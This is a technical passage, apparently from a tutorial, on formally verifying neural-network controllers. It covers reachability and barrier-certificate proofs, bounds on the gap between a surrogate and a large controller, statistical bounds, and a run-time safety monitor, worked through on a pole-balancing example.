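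The choice of proof depends on how long the controller must run. A docking manoeuvre ends after a known time, so a bounded-time proof can cover all of it, but cruise control has no such limit. A surrogate that serves as the fallback controller may have to take over at any moment and run for an unknown time, which is a strong reason to look for an invariant set.

### Bounded time: following the reachable set

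Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, describe a tool that computes the reachable set one control step at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the plant can be in, and compute a set that contains every command the network can issue there.
2. Hold the command constant and push the set of states through the plant's equations until the next command is due. POLAR divides this interval into short segments and encloses the motion in each, because a plant can leave the safe set and come back between two commands.
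3. Take the set at the end of the last segment as the new starting set, and repeat for the required number of steps.

If none of the enclosing sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the steps they cover, but this doesn't prove that it stays safe afterward.

The first step is the hard one. The earlier crude calculation, which uses only the range of each term, would put the pole's next state within ±3.9.

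POLAR instead describes the command by a *Taylor model*, a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. Standard Taylor models need smooth functions, but a ReLU has a corner at zero. POLAR therefore uses Bernstein polynomials, which it builds from a function's values at evenly spaced points, so the function only has to be continuous.

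The simplest Bernstein polynomial is the straight line between the function's two end points. Over the range from -2 to 2, ReLU(x) rises from 0 to 2, so the line is 0.5x + 1. It is nowhere below the ReLU, and the gap is largest at x = 0, where the line is at 1 and the ReLU at 0. POLAR lowers the line by half the gap and gets 0.5x + 0.5, with a remainder of ±0.5. The surrogate's other neuron, ReLU(-x), becomes -0.5x + 0.5 with the same remainder. Combining the two with weights of -0.7 and 0.7 gives

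u = -0.7x, give or take 0.7.

The next state is then 1.2x - 0.7x = 0.5x, give or take 0.8 including the wind, which puts it within ±1.8. This estimate is loose, since the true bound is ±1.1, but it lies inside the safe set, unlike the crude one. A quadratic Bernstein polynomial tightens the estimate to ±1.45.

The second step shows why over-approximation grows. The state is now 0.5 times the starting state, give or take 0.8. The polynomial part still cancels correctly and shrinks to 0.25 times the starting state. The remainder is an interval with no variable attached, so nothing cancels. The plant multiplies it by 1.2 and the network by 0.7, and the two products add up to 1.52, although the true combined effect is only 0.4. With the wind and the new approximation error, the bound for the second step comes to 2.75, and the proof fails. Huang and colleagues warn that a remainder that grows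 like this reduces the method to interval arithmetic.

The same loss occurs inside a network. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a - b, and the next adds the results. The sum is 2a, so it lies within ±2 if a and b are within ±1, but a tool that computes an interval after each layer gets ±4. POLAR avoids this with *symbolic remainders*. It multiplies together the weight matrices that a remainder has yet to pass through before it computes an interval.

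For the pole, the failure at the second step is harmless. The first step already showed that |x| ≤ 2 leads into |x| ≤ 1.8, so the set is invariant and the second step is unnecessary. Whenever a reachability tool finds that a set has moved inside itself, engineers can stop there and claim safety for all time, provided the motion between commands was safe as well. (They can also run short reachability computations during operation, as part of the monitor.)

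### Unbounded time: invariant sets and barrier certificates

Few plants show an invariant set after one step of calculation, so somebody usually has to propose one and then check it. For a plant that moves continuously, the proposal often takes the form of a *barrier certificate*. This is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
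- Wherever B equals zero, the plant's motion makes B decrease.

A plant that starts safe would have to pass through B = 0 to reach an unsafe state, and the third condition guarantees that it turns back at every such point. The argument assumes no time limit, so the plant stays safe indefinitely.

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) presents an automatic search for such functions. The method simulates the closed loop from random states and fits a quadratic function that decreases along the recorded runs. The solver dReal then looks for a state where the function fails to decrease. If it finds one, a simulation from that state supplies new data for the next fit. Once dReal finds no more such states, the method chooses a level of the function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones,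 and dReal checks this separation too. The search can end without a result.

They used this to prove that a simulated car controlled by a neural network stays near its path, and they report that the method handled networks with a thousand neurons. That is a large number for a closed-loop proof, but the network had a single hidden layer and the plant had only two state variables, the car's distance from the path and its angle to it. The proof also assumes a straight path, although the network was trained on a path with bends.

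### Reusing a proof about the plant

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, uses existing engineering knowledge, such as braking distances, to verify a neural network controller. It starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the safe commands for each state without choosing among them. A single proof, done in a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, establishes that the plant stays in an invariant set as long as every command comes from the envelope. The verifier then has to check that the network's command is in the envelope for every state in the invariant set. This check involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so the verifier does not have to follow the plant's motion.

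Their main example is a car that approaches another car driving at constant speed. The state consists of the distance p and the relative speed v, and the strongest braking is B. The invariant set is

p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B),

so the car always has room to brake. The envelope allows full braking in every state. It allows another command if the car would still have room to brake after 0.1 seconds of it, the longest time between two commands, and would not hit the other car in the meantime. If the car starts in the invariant set and the network picks a command from the envelope, the car is still in the set when the next command is due, and the argument repeats for a trip of any length.

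The condition contains v², which most network verifiers cannot handle because they accept only linear conditions. The tool N³V encloses the curve of v² between straight segments and passes the simplified problem to an ordinary verifier. This can produce spurious counterexamples, so N³V checks each one against the original formula. The check is tractable because the ReLU network is linear within each region N³V examines, which leaves only the distance and the speed as unknowns.

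Teuber and colleagues trained two networks for this task, one with two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and one with four layers. The analyses took between 47 and 300 seconds and covered distances up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. N³V found the larger network unsafe. About 3 percent of its inputs led to commands outside the envelope, and some of these caused crashes in simulation. One such command came at a distance of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. With B = 100, the braking distance is 25²/200, or about 3.1, so braking would still have prevented the crash.

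They then retrained the network twice, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the unsafe regions. The retrained network was provably safe except when the distance was below 0.08 and the relative speed was between -2 and 0.1. They suggest an emergency brake as a backup for those cases.

Reachability tools did poorly on the same problem. Teuber and colleagues tested four of them on only 0.009 percent of the states that N³V covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, which is a single control step. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned no verdict in any of the configurations tried. Teuber and colleagues developed N³V themselves, and their comparison leaves out the work of proving the envelope safe. But that proof carries over to every later version of the network, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the surrogate.

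The method also works on a harder plant, but it can take hours. N³V was applied to a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 270 neurons each, the largest it had handled. For an intruder in level flight, it proved two of eight cases safe in about 20 minutes each. In each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions and took four to five and a half hours. A surrogate can easily be this small, although Teuber and colleagues trained the cruise-control networks directly rather than distilling them from a larger controller.

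### When the proof fails

A failed proof may mean that the surrogate is unsafe, or only that the calculation was too coarse. The quickest check is to simulate the closed loop from the state the tool reports. If the plant leaves the safe set, the surrogate is unsafe. If the plant stays inside, the surrogate may still be unsafe, because a nearby state or a different sequence of disturbances could drive the plant out.

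With an invariant set, a third possibility is that the proposed set was wrong. For example, the pole surrogate does not keep the pole within |x| ≤ 0.15, because a gust can carry it from 0.15 to 0.175. This is a real counterexample to the claim, but the pole is in no danger, and the claim can be fixed by using a larger set. Similarly, a command outside a control envelope breaks the safety argument but does not necessarily cause a crash.

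If the calculation was too coarse, splitting the input range often helps. For the pole, one cut at x = 0 is enough. On the half from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(-x) is 0, so no approximation is left and the bound drops from 1.8 to the exact 1.1. A larger network has many points where a ReLU changes slope, so it needs many more cuts.

If the counterexample is real, the surrogate needs more training around it. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) alternates between verification and this kind of training. Its verifier follows boxes of states step by step until one leaves the safe set. At that point it is too late to recover, so VESPA traces the box back through its recorded actions to an earlier region, 10 steps back in one of the two test problems. Half of the next training runs start from such regions, and then the verifier runs again.

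On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the controllers began with an average of 63.8 verified steps out of the 200 required, and VESPA raised this to at least 92.7. The same loop without counterexamples reached 85.2, but took ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. The verifier did not prove any controller safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. The controllers' average score on the task also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On the second task, driving a car up a hill, VESPA produced a full proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the loop without counterexamples. Most of the gain on this task came from plain retraining and repeated checking.

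VESPA works on decision trees, which issue one fixed action in each box-shaped region, and its verifier relies on this. The training half of the loop should also work for a ReLU surrogate, but another tool would have to do the verification. For a distilled surrogate, the commands for the new training states need the same check for faults as the rest of the training data. VESPA also needs known plant equations, its proofs cover only a limited time, and some of its "unsafe" verdicts may be false. Few were false on the hill problem, where 98.6 percent of the starting regions without a proof contained a run that missed the goal.

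König and colleagues also found a tree that had a near-maximal average score but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A thousand test runs would almost certainly have missed these failures.

Sometimes no amount of training helps, and safety can be claimed only for a smaller set of states. The weak motor described earlier, which can push no harder than 0.3, had a limit of 1.5 on the tilt in still air. Against the worst gust, full effort from x = 1 gives 1.2 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the pole just holds its position. From any larger tilt, the worst gust makes the tilt grow, whatever the controller does. The largest invariant set is therefore |x| ≤ 1, and a surrogate that acts as the fallback controller has to take over before the pole leaves it.

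### What a valid proof still assumes

The proof concerns a set of equations, and the real plant may behave differently. Prebet and colleagues found such a mismatch before they had any hardware, in a published case study about highway driving. Their specification had three actions, which were to brake, hold speed and accelerate, but in the simulator "brake" only lowered the target speed by one notch. If a car was driving at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15, and the car still sped up. A proof based on the written specification would have been correct but would not have applied to that car.

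They switched the simulator to direct braking and trained a new network. N³V found 14,917 unsafe regions for scenes with two cars. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal simulated traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. The proof allows the front car to brake hard at any time, but the simulated traffic rarely did so, and the network had not learned to account for it.

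In a second attempt, they added emergency braking to the training and cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier. The new network drove 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. N³V still found 11,059 unsafe regions, this time for scenes with two to five cars, and simulations started from those regions led to thousands of crashes.

Some of these crashes contradicted the proof. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 with the front car braking hard, the car crashed even when it performed an emergency stop that the proof guaranteed to be safe. These crashes occurred because the simulator advances in fixed time steps and introduces an error at each one. With smaller steps, the crashes during emergency stops disappeared, while almost all of those caused by the network remained. Anyone who uses a simulator to separate real counterexamples from spurious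 ones should therefore repeat the run with smaller steps.

Most proofs also assume that the surrogate receives the exact state. The pole surrogate can tolerate some sensor error. If its sensor is off by up to 0.1, the command is off by up to 0.07, which acts like extra wind. States with |x| ≤ 2 then lead to states with |x| ≤ 1.17, and the pole settles within 0.34 of upright instead of within 0.2.

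Finally, the proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real chip rounds every number. Tuncali and colleagues assume that the deployed controller uses the same weights and functions as the proof. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that tiny errors can invalidate a proved envelope. In their example, a robot can only stand still or drive towards a wall, and it may choose any speed that does not take it past the wall before the next command. With exact arithmetic, this is always safe. But a robot that has reached the wall must choose a speed of exactly zero, and the smallest rounding error pushes it into the wall. Stopping earlier does not help, because the errors add up and the robot cannot back away. The envelope works only if the robot may also reverse.

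VerSAILLE's cruise-control example had the same weakness. Its envelope for continuously adjustable acceleration did not tolerate errors in the network's output. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert changed the envelope and then verified the network, assuming that an opponent may alter its commands within a fixed limit. A second tool, Daisy, generated code for the chip with rounding errors guaranteed to stay below that limit.

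An invariant set can tolerate some error in the commands if every state in it moves to the set's interior at the next step. Under the surrogate, a pole that starts with |x| ≤ 2 has |x| ≤ 1.1 after one step, so each command could be wrong by up to 0.9 before the pole could leave the safe set. Sensor errors and rounding take up a little of this margin, and the difference between the surrogate's commands and the large controller's must stay within the rest.

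## Bounding the difference between the surrogate and the large controller

The proof for the pole surrogate holds even if each command is off by up to 0.9, whatever the cause. If the large controller's command never differs from the surrogate's by more than 0.9, the proof covers the large controller too.

### Carrying the proof over

Let s(x) be the surrogate's command, c(x) the large controller's command and d(x) = c(x) - s(x) the discrepancy. When the large controller is in charge, the pole obeys

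x' = 1.2x + c(x) + w = 1.2x + s(x) + [d(x) + w].

The discrepancy d(x) acts like extra wind on the surrogate's closed loop. If |d(x)| is at most D throughout the safe set, the discrepancy and the wind together are at most D + 0.1 in magnitude. A pole that starts with |x| ≤ 2 then has |x| ≤ 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 + D = 1.1 + D after one step, so it stays in the safe set if D is at most 0.9. The bound on |d(x)| only has to hold inside the safe set, because repeating this argument at each step shows that the pole never leaves it.

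In a bounded-time proof, engineers widen the surrogate's command range by the difference bound D on both sides at every step. The resulting sets of states contain every state the large controller can produce, as long as those sets stay inside the region where D is valid.

This method can reject a safe controller. Suppose the large pole controller has no fault and commands -1.2x everywhere. It differs from the surrogate by 0.5|x|, which reaches 1.0 at the edge of the safe set. The bound on the next state is then 2.1, so the proof fails, although the large controller brings the pole within 0.1 of upright. The bound is loose because it also covers discrepancies that push the pole outward, whereas this one always pushes the pole back toward upright.

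A surrogate that imitates the large controller more closely solves the problem. With u = -0.9x, the surrogate's loop is x' = 0.3x + w, which tolerates errors of up to 2 - 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.3. The discrepancy is now at most 0.6, so the proof succeeds. In this example, the closer match reduces the discrepancy and also makes the surrogate a better controller, which increases the tolerance. If the large controller steered close to the limits, imitating it more closely would still reduce the discrepancy but might also reduce the tolerance.

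Engineers can also make the proof work for the original surrogate by replacing the single bound on the size of the discrepancy, which is too weak, with a one-sided bound on each half of the safe set. For x between 0 and 2, the discrepancy lies between -1.0 and 0, so the next state lies between -1.1 and 1.1. By symmetry, the next state has the same bounds for x between -2 and 0.

Recomputing the bound D as the reachable set shrinks also helps. With the second surrogate and D fixed at 0.6, the guaranteed range never gets smaller than ±1.0. If engineers recompute D for each new range, the guaranteed range shrinks towards ±0.25.

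With the large controller's usual fault, the discrepancy inside the faulty band reaches 2.27 for the first surrogate and 2.49 for the second, far more than either proof tolerates. Both proofs correctly fail, provided the method used to find D detects a band only 0.1 wide.

### Merging the two networks

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, compute a proved bound by building a single network that outputs the discrepancy:

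1. Stack the first layers of the two networks, so that both receive the same input.
2. Run the remaining layers side by side, with no connections between the two networks.
3. If one network has fewer layers, pad it with layers that pass their values on unchanged.
4. Add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other.

An ordinary reachability tool then encloses every output the merged network can produce over a chosen input range, and the largest of them is the bound. If the bound is at most ε, Xiang and Shao call the two networks *approximately bisimilar* with precision ε. The networks must take the same inputs but may differ in depth and width, so the method suits a distilled surrogate.

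The method was tested on 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and its surrogate has two layers of 10. One standard safety property was then checked on each surrogate, with the unsafe region enlarged by ε. The table groups the results.

| Original network | Result from the copy | Networks | ε | Time to verify the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
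| Safe | proof carries over | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s |
| Safe | inconclusive | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s |
| Unsafe | inconclusive | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s |

No copy produced a false proof. Among the safe networks, the proof carried over whenever ε was below about 0.03 and never when it was higher.

The method reduces total verification time by only 19 percent, from 2,238 seconds to about 1,805. Verifying all the copies took 13 seconds, but the nine inconclusive cases still require an analysis of the original network. The six safe networks whose copies were too inaccurate account for 80 percent of the original verification time, so the method mostly helped with networks that were already easy to verify. Xiang and Shao also don't report how long it took to compute ε, and that time may have cancelled the saving.

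Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction*, apply the bound, which they call the *model reduction precision* ρ, to a closed-loop system. Their example is a car with adaptive cruise control following another car that starts to brake. They replaced a controller that has five layers of 20 neurons with one that has two layers of 5, and found a ρ of 1.0234 for the commanded acceleration. They then computed the reachable set over 300 control steps (three seconds), widening the command range at each step. This took 1.1 seconds, compared with 12.4 seconds for the original controller, again excluding the time to compute ρ.

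The plant makes this an easy test. An acceleration error of 1.02 can shift the car by less than 5 units of distance in three seconds, while the cars start at least 83 units apart and need a gap of about 52. The margin for such an error would be much smaller in a longer run or when balancing a pole.

The published algorithm also appears to contain an error. It widens the command range by ρ/2 on each side, but the paper's definition of ρ requires the full ρ. For example, the first pole surrogate's commands lie within ±1.4 and ρ is 1.0, so the published formula puts the large controller's commands within ±1.9. But at x = 2, the fault-free large controller commands -2.4. In the cruise-control experiment, the sets computed with ρ/2 still enclosed those of the original controller, but the formula does not guarantee this. Using the full ρ would enlarge the sets and probably leave the computation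 time almost unchanged.

### Following the difference through the layers

The tool computes a loose bound for a merged network if it treats the two halves as unrelated. For the fault-free pole controller, interval arithmetic puts the large controller's command within ±2.4 and the surrogate's within ±1.4. Adding these gives a bound of ±3.8 on the difference, almost four times its true maximum.

*Differential verification* avoids much of this loss by tracking the difference itself. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, who credit the idea to Paulsen and colleagues, push a set of inputs through both networks in step. At every layer, their tool VeryDiff also computes a set that encloses the difference between the two networks' values. If one network multiplies its values h by weights W, and the other multiplies its values g by weights V, the difference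 is

Wh - Vg = (W - V)h + V(h - g).

Similar weights make the first term small, and similar values make the second small. In the pole example, both networks have the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x), so h - g is zero. The output weights differ by -0.5 and 0.5, and each neuron's value lies between 0 and 2. Even plain interval arithmetic now gives the exact answer, ±1.0.

This depends on the neurons being in matching order. If the surrogate's two neurons are swapped, it computes the same commands, but the same interval calculation gives ±6.6, which is worse than analyzing the two networks separately. A pruned copy of the large controller keeps its neurons in place, but a distilled surrogate's neurons usually don't match the controller's because it starts from its own random weights. The method also requires both networks to have the same number of layers, although their widths may differ.

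Teuber, Kern and colleagues report median speedups of more than 10x in eight of nine comparisons for numerical differences, and 4.5x in the ninth. They describe the advantage as applying to networks with similar weight structures, so an engineer shouldn't expect it for an arbitrary surrogate. Pruning the large controller and retraining what remains would produce a surrogate better suited to the tool, but it would be as deep as the original.

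For controllers that choose among a few fixed actions, engineers need to know whether both networks choose the same action. A small difference between the networks' scores does not guarantee this, because it can change which action ranks first when the top scores are close. Teuber, Kern and colleagues found that differential verification does not help establish whether the choices match, and they argue that this limitation is fundamental. They propose a weaker property that accounts for the network's confidence in its choice, which VeryDiff can verify over larger parts of the input space.

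### Shrinking the large network inside the proof

Another approach builds the error into the small network from the start. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) remove neurons whose outputs barely change over the inputs under study and add the full range of those neurons' possible contributions to the next layer.

For example, suppose three neurons always output between 0.98 and 1.00, and the next neuron multiplies them by 2, -1 and 3. Together they contribute between 3.90 and 4.02. The method deletes the three neurons and adds this interval to the next neuron's constant term. The reduced network then outputs a range instead of a single number, and this range always contains the original network's output. A proof that the reduced network is safe therefore also proves that the original is safe, without a separate bound on the difference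 between them.

The method works with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, including ReLU and tanh. But the reduced network is valid only for the input set the engineers chose. If the closed loop moves to states outside that set, the neurons may no longer be nearly constant, and the tool may have to build another reduction.

Some reductions introduce no error. Over the range from 0.5 to 2, the pole controller's neuron ReLU(-x) always outputs 0, so deleting it doesn't change the controller's output. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes a method that deletes neurons that are always off and merges those that are always on into a smaller number. Over the whole safe set, each of the pole controller's two neurons is on for some states and off for others, so neither reduction applies.

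*DeepAbstract* (2020), an earlier method, merges neurons that have similar outputs on a dataset. It keeps one neuron as the representative and adds the other's outgoing weight to it. Similar outputs on a dataset do not bound the error on other inputs. According to Ladner and Althoff, 80 to 90 percent of the neurons remain when this kind of clustering has to provide formal error bounds. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses merging with guaranteed intervals to extend a proof about a reduced network to the original.

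All of these methods are for analyzing the large controller. They do not produce a good fallback controller, because a network that encloses the large controller's behavior also encloses its faults.

### When a proved bound is worth its cost

Engineers build a surrogate because the large controller is too big to analyze, but the merged network used to bound the difference between the two contains both networks in full. Teuber, Kern and colleagues note that checking whether two ReLU networks always stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as verifying one network. A proved bound can therefore save work only if it lets engineers analyze the large controller less often or less precisely.

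A closed-loop proof requires analyzing the controller at every control step, 300 times in the cruise-control example, while the discrepancy bound requires only one analysis. That analysis may take much longer than a single step because it has to cover a wide range of states. But engineers can reuse the bound when they change the starting region, the disturbances or the plant, and repeat only the surrogate's proof, as long as the states stay in the range they analyzed. In the cruise-control experiment, each proof was about 11 seconds faster with the surrogate. If computing ρ had taken a minute, the method would have saved time overall from the sixth proof onward.

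A loose bound can also be enough. For the second pole surrogate, the true discrepancy is 0.6 and the proof tolerates 1.3, so a bound twice as large as necessary would still be small enough. For the first surrogate, even an exact bound on the size of the discrepancy fails, so more computing time would not help. The tolerance depends only on the surrogate and the plant, so it makes sense to calculate it first and then test sampled states for a discrepancy that exceeds it. One such state shows that the proof cannot succeed in this form.

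Engineers who can write down a control envelope may not need the discrepancy bound, because they can check the large controller directly against the envelope. At x = 2, any command between -4.3 and -0.5 keeps the pole in the safe set. The first surrogate's proof covers only commands within 0.9 of the surrogate's own, from -2.3 to -0.5. The large controller's command of -2.4 is safe but falls just outside that range. The surrogate is more useful for plants where nobody has derived an envelope, because its proof supplies one, although a narrower one.

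A proved bound is still unrealistic for some controllers, because current tools must be able to handle the merged network over the whole operating range. For controllers with thousands of neurons, and for those that steer from camera images, engineers will probably have to settle for a statistical bound.

### Estimating the bound from random runs

*Bridging Dimensions* reports the most complete attempt to transfer a surrogate's proof to an image-based controller. Geng and colleagues trained controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum, drive a car up a hill and balance a pole on a cart. The pendulum controller receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and the angular velocity. Its surrogates have two layers of 20 neurons and receive the angle and angular velocity. Geng and colleagues computed the surrogates' reachable sets with POLAR.

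To bound the discrepancy, they used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works without any knowledge of how the networks behave inside:

1. Divide the starting states into small regions, 64 of them for the pendulum.
2. Draw 60 random starting states in each region and simulate a run from each.
3. Record the largest discrepancy in each run.
4. Sort the 60 values and use the 58th smallest as the bound.

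The 58th value gives 95 percent because the value from one more random run is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is among the 58 smallest is therefore 58/61, or 95.1 percent. For k runs and a permitted failure rate α, the rank is (k + 1)(1 - α), rounded up. The argument requires only that all runs, including the new one, are independent draws from the same distribution.

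The 95 percent is an average over all possible sets of 60 runs. Coverage from a particular set may be lower, and a binomial calculation shows that about one bound in 20 covers less than 90 percent of new runs. With 64 regions, about three would have such a bound.

Geng and colleagues tried two versions of the bound. The *trajectory version* measures how far apart the plant's states get under the two controllers from the same starting state, and enlarges the surrogate's finished reachable set by that distance. The *action version* measures the difference between the controllers' commands and widens the command range by that amount at every step, as in the pole calculation. The table shows the percentage of safe starting cells that each version verified, using four surrogates for the pendulum and the cart and ten for the car. "Random runs alone" is a form of conformal prediction that uses the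 same data but no surrogates.

| Task | Random runs alone | Trajectory version | Action version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6 | 79.4 | 40.5 |
| Car on a hill | 46.9 | 72.1 | 26.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 67.0 | 74.5 | 72.4 |

The trajectory version beat random runs alone in all three tasks, so the surrogates' reachability proofs contributed something that sampling did not. The action version did worse than random runs alone in two of the tasks. It has to allow for the worst discrepancy in the worst direction at every step, even if the real differences mostly cancel out. Using several surrogates helped the action version a great deal. With only one for the pendulum, it verified 6 percent of the safe cells.

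The trajectory version's bound holds only until the end of the simulated runs, so it cannot establish an invariant set. A monitor that compares the two networks needs a bound on how much their individual commands differ, and the trajectory version doesn't provide one.

For either version, few of the "safe" verdicts were wrong. With several surrogates, the highest figure was 2.1 percent, for the trajectory version on the hill, below the permitted 5 percent. Geng and colleagues checked the verdicts by simulating ten runs from each cell, so the reference is approximate. A "safe" verdict means only that the plant is in the goal region at the end, after 20 to 60 steps, and does not cover what happens before then.

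The paper's formal definition of the action version compares the large controller's command from its own run with the surrogate's command from a separate run, so the two may be responding to different states. The algorithm in the appendix compares both commands at the same state, as the disturbance argument requires.

The approach assumes that a given state always produces the same image. When Geng and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state before generating the image, the trajectory version's share for the pendulum fell from 79.4 to 52.7 percent. Almost all of the remaining "safe" verdicts were correct, so the noise mainly reduced coverage.

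If a bound is too large, the procedure splits the region and trains a new surrogate for each part. Repeating this until a bound looks small enough favours samples that give a small bound by chance, so engineers should compute the final bound from fresh runs.

### What a 95 percent bound can miss

A valid statistical bound can fail to reveal a dangerous fault, as with the faulty pole controller. The fault fills 2.5 percent of the safe set, so there is about an 8 percent chance that none of 100 uniformly random comparisons falls inside it.

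The 95 percent bound misses the fault far more often than that. For 100 samples, the bound is the 96th smallest value, so the four largest don't affect it. The fault raises the bound only if at least five samples land in the band, which happens about 11 percent of the time. In the other 89 percent of cases, the bound for the second surrogate is at most 0.6, below the tolerance of 1.3. The closed-loop calculation then succeeds even though the controller makes the pole fall from x = 1.05.

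The bound is still statistically valid, because it allows 5 percent exceptions and the fault causes 2.5 percent, but it would be a mistake to read it as covering every state. Geng and colleagues do something similar in their main theorems, where they claim that the enlarged set contains the large controller's entire reachable set with 95 percent probability. Their sampling argument covers one random start, and their published proofs extend it to all starts without justification. The pole is a counterexample, since the faulty controller's reachable set includes states beyond 2.6 and the enlarged set usually stops at 1.3. The experiments support a weaker claim, about the share of random starts that stay inside the enlarged set.

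The choice of samples matters as much as the percentage. If engineers sampled only from the operating logs, where the pole stays within 0.1 of upright, the second surrogate would differ from the large controller by at most 0.03. This bound would be accurate for routine operation but useless if an unexpected push tilted the pole beyond that range.

A stricter percentage helps with the one-variable pole. At 99 percent, the bound from 100 samples is the largest sampled value, so a single sample in the band is enough to raise it. But if there are three state variables and the fault fills one part in 64,000, a bound that permits a smaller fraction of exceptions than that needs at least 64,000 samples. With 64,000 samples, there is still about a 37 percent chance that none of them lands in the fault.

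A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee adds a separate confidence level to account for unlucky samples. For example, suppose engineers want 99.9 percent confidence that the discrepancy exceeds a fixed limit in at most 1 percent of states. They need to test 688 random states and find the discrepancy within the limit in all of them, because a controller that exceeded the limit in more than 1 percent of states would pass all 688 comparisons less than once in a thousand tries. A controller with the pole's fault would almost certainly fail this test.

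*Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri, Blohm and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of guarantee to distillation. It assumes that a verifier can prove the small network robust, meaning that slight changes to an input do not change its decision. It derives how many samples the distillation needs for this robustness to carry over to the large network with a PAC guarantee. A surrogate needs the same kind of transfer, but the result concerns a network on its own, without a plant. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) proposes probabilistic robustness guarantees for classifiers.

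For a controller that works from physical measurements, PAC samples take little computation, because each one requires a single evaluation of both networks and no simulation. Ruling out faults that fill more than 1/64,000 of the state space, with 99.9 percent confidence, takes about 442,000 samples, which a computer can easily process if the networks are of moderate size. Smaller faults could remain, and a disturbance could still carry the plant into one of them.

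## Building the run-time monitor

The monitor checks each command from the large controller just before it takes effect. This avoids relying on a discrepancy bound, which describes the controller before it goes into service and, if it is statistical, allows exceptions. If the check is sound, it doesn't matter how the controller arrived at the command or whether anyone has found all its faults.

### One control period

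Each time the pole controller is due to issue a command, the monitor goes through four steps:

1. Read the sensors and check that the state is in the range the surrogate's proof covers, here |x| ≤ 2.
2. Collect the commands that the large controller and the surrogate compute from the same reading.
3. Apply an acceptance rule to the large controller's command.
4. Send that command to the motor if it passes, or the surrogate's command if it fails.

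If a plant needs a command every 20 milliseconds, the large controller and the monitor must together finish within that time. If either is late, the monitor should treat the large controller's command as rejected and send the surrogate's, which takes very little time to compute. The worst-case time therefore matters more than the average. A check that normally takes 5 milliseconds but sometimes takes 30 will sometimes miss the deadline, and many checks are slowest near the edge of the safe set, where they matter most.

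### Three acceptance rules

The simplest rule compares the two commands. The surrogate's proof tolerates an error of up to 0.9 in each command, so the monitor can accept any command u within 0.9 of the surrogate's:

|u + 0.7x| ≤ 0.9 (fixed threshold).

The limit of 0.9 comes from the worst case, a pole at the edge of the safe set. Closer to upright there is more room for error, so the threshold can depend on the tilt:

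|u + 0.7x| ≤ 1.9 - 0.5|x| (moving threshold).

The last rule ignores the surrogate's command and predicts where the large controller's command would take the pole:

|1.2x + u| ≤ 1.9 (next-state check).

The limit is 1.9 instead of 2 because a gust can add 0.1. Under all three rules, an accepted command leaves the pole within |x| ≤ 2 at the next step. The table shows which commands each rule accepts at four tilts.

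| Tilt x | Large controller's command | Fixed threshold accepts | Moving threshold accepts | Next-state check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -0.9 to 0.9 | -1.9 to 1.9 | -1.9 to 1.9 |
| 1.05 (fault) | +1.5 | -1.635 to 0.165 | -2.11 to 0.64 | -3.16 to 0.64 |
| 1.85 | -2.22 | -2.195 to -0.395 | -2.27 to -0.32 | -4.12 to -0.32 |
| 1.95 | -2.34 | -2.265 to -0.465 | -2.29 to -0.44 | -4.24 to -0.44 |

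All three rules reject the faulty commands throughout the faulty band, including the one at x = 1.05. The fixed threshold also rejects the large controller's healthy commands when |x| is above 1.8, and the moving threshold does so when |x| is above 1.9. These rejections are false alarms, because each of those commands would bring the pole within 0.1 of upright. The next-state check never rejects a healthy command.

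The false alarms occur because the two thresholds limit disagreement in both directions, although only commands that push the pole outward are dangerous. When the pole is tipped to the positive side, the moving threshold and the next-state check have the same upper limit, but the moving threshold has a tighter lower limit, which rejects commands that correct the tilt faster than the surrogate would.

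These false alarms would be rare because the pole is almost always near upright, but they would happen just after a hard push, when the large controller's fast recovery is most useful. From x = 1.95, the surrogate's slower correction can leave the pole in the faulty band.

A closer surrogate can make the fixed threshold good enough. With u = -0.9x, the proof tolerates an error of up to 1.3, and the healthy large controller never differs from the surrogate by more than 0.6. Any threshold from 0.6 to 1.3 catches the fault without raising false alarms. Engineers should therefore compare the tolerance with the largest healthy discrepancy before building anything more complicated. If they instead set the threshold from a 95 percent bound on sampled discrepancies, up to 5 percent of ordinary situations may set off an alarm, and the threshold doesn't ensure safety unless it is also below the tolerance.

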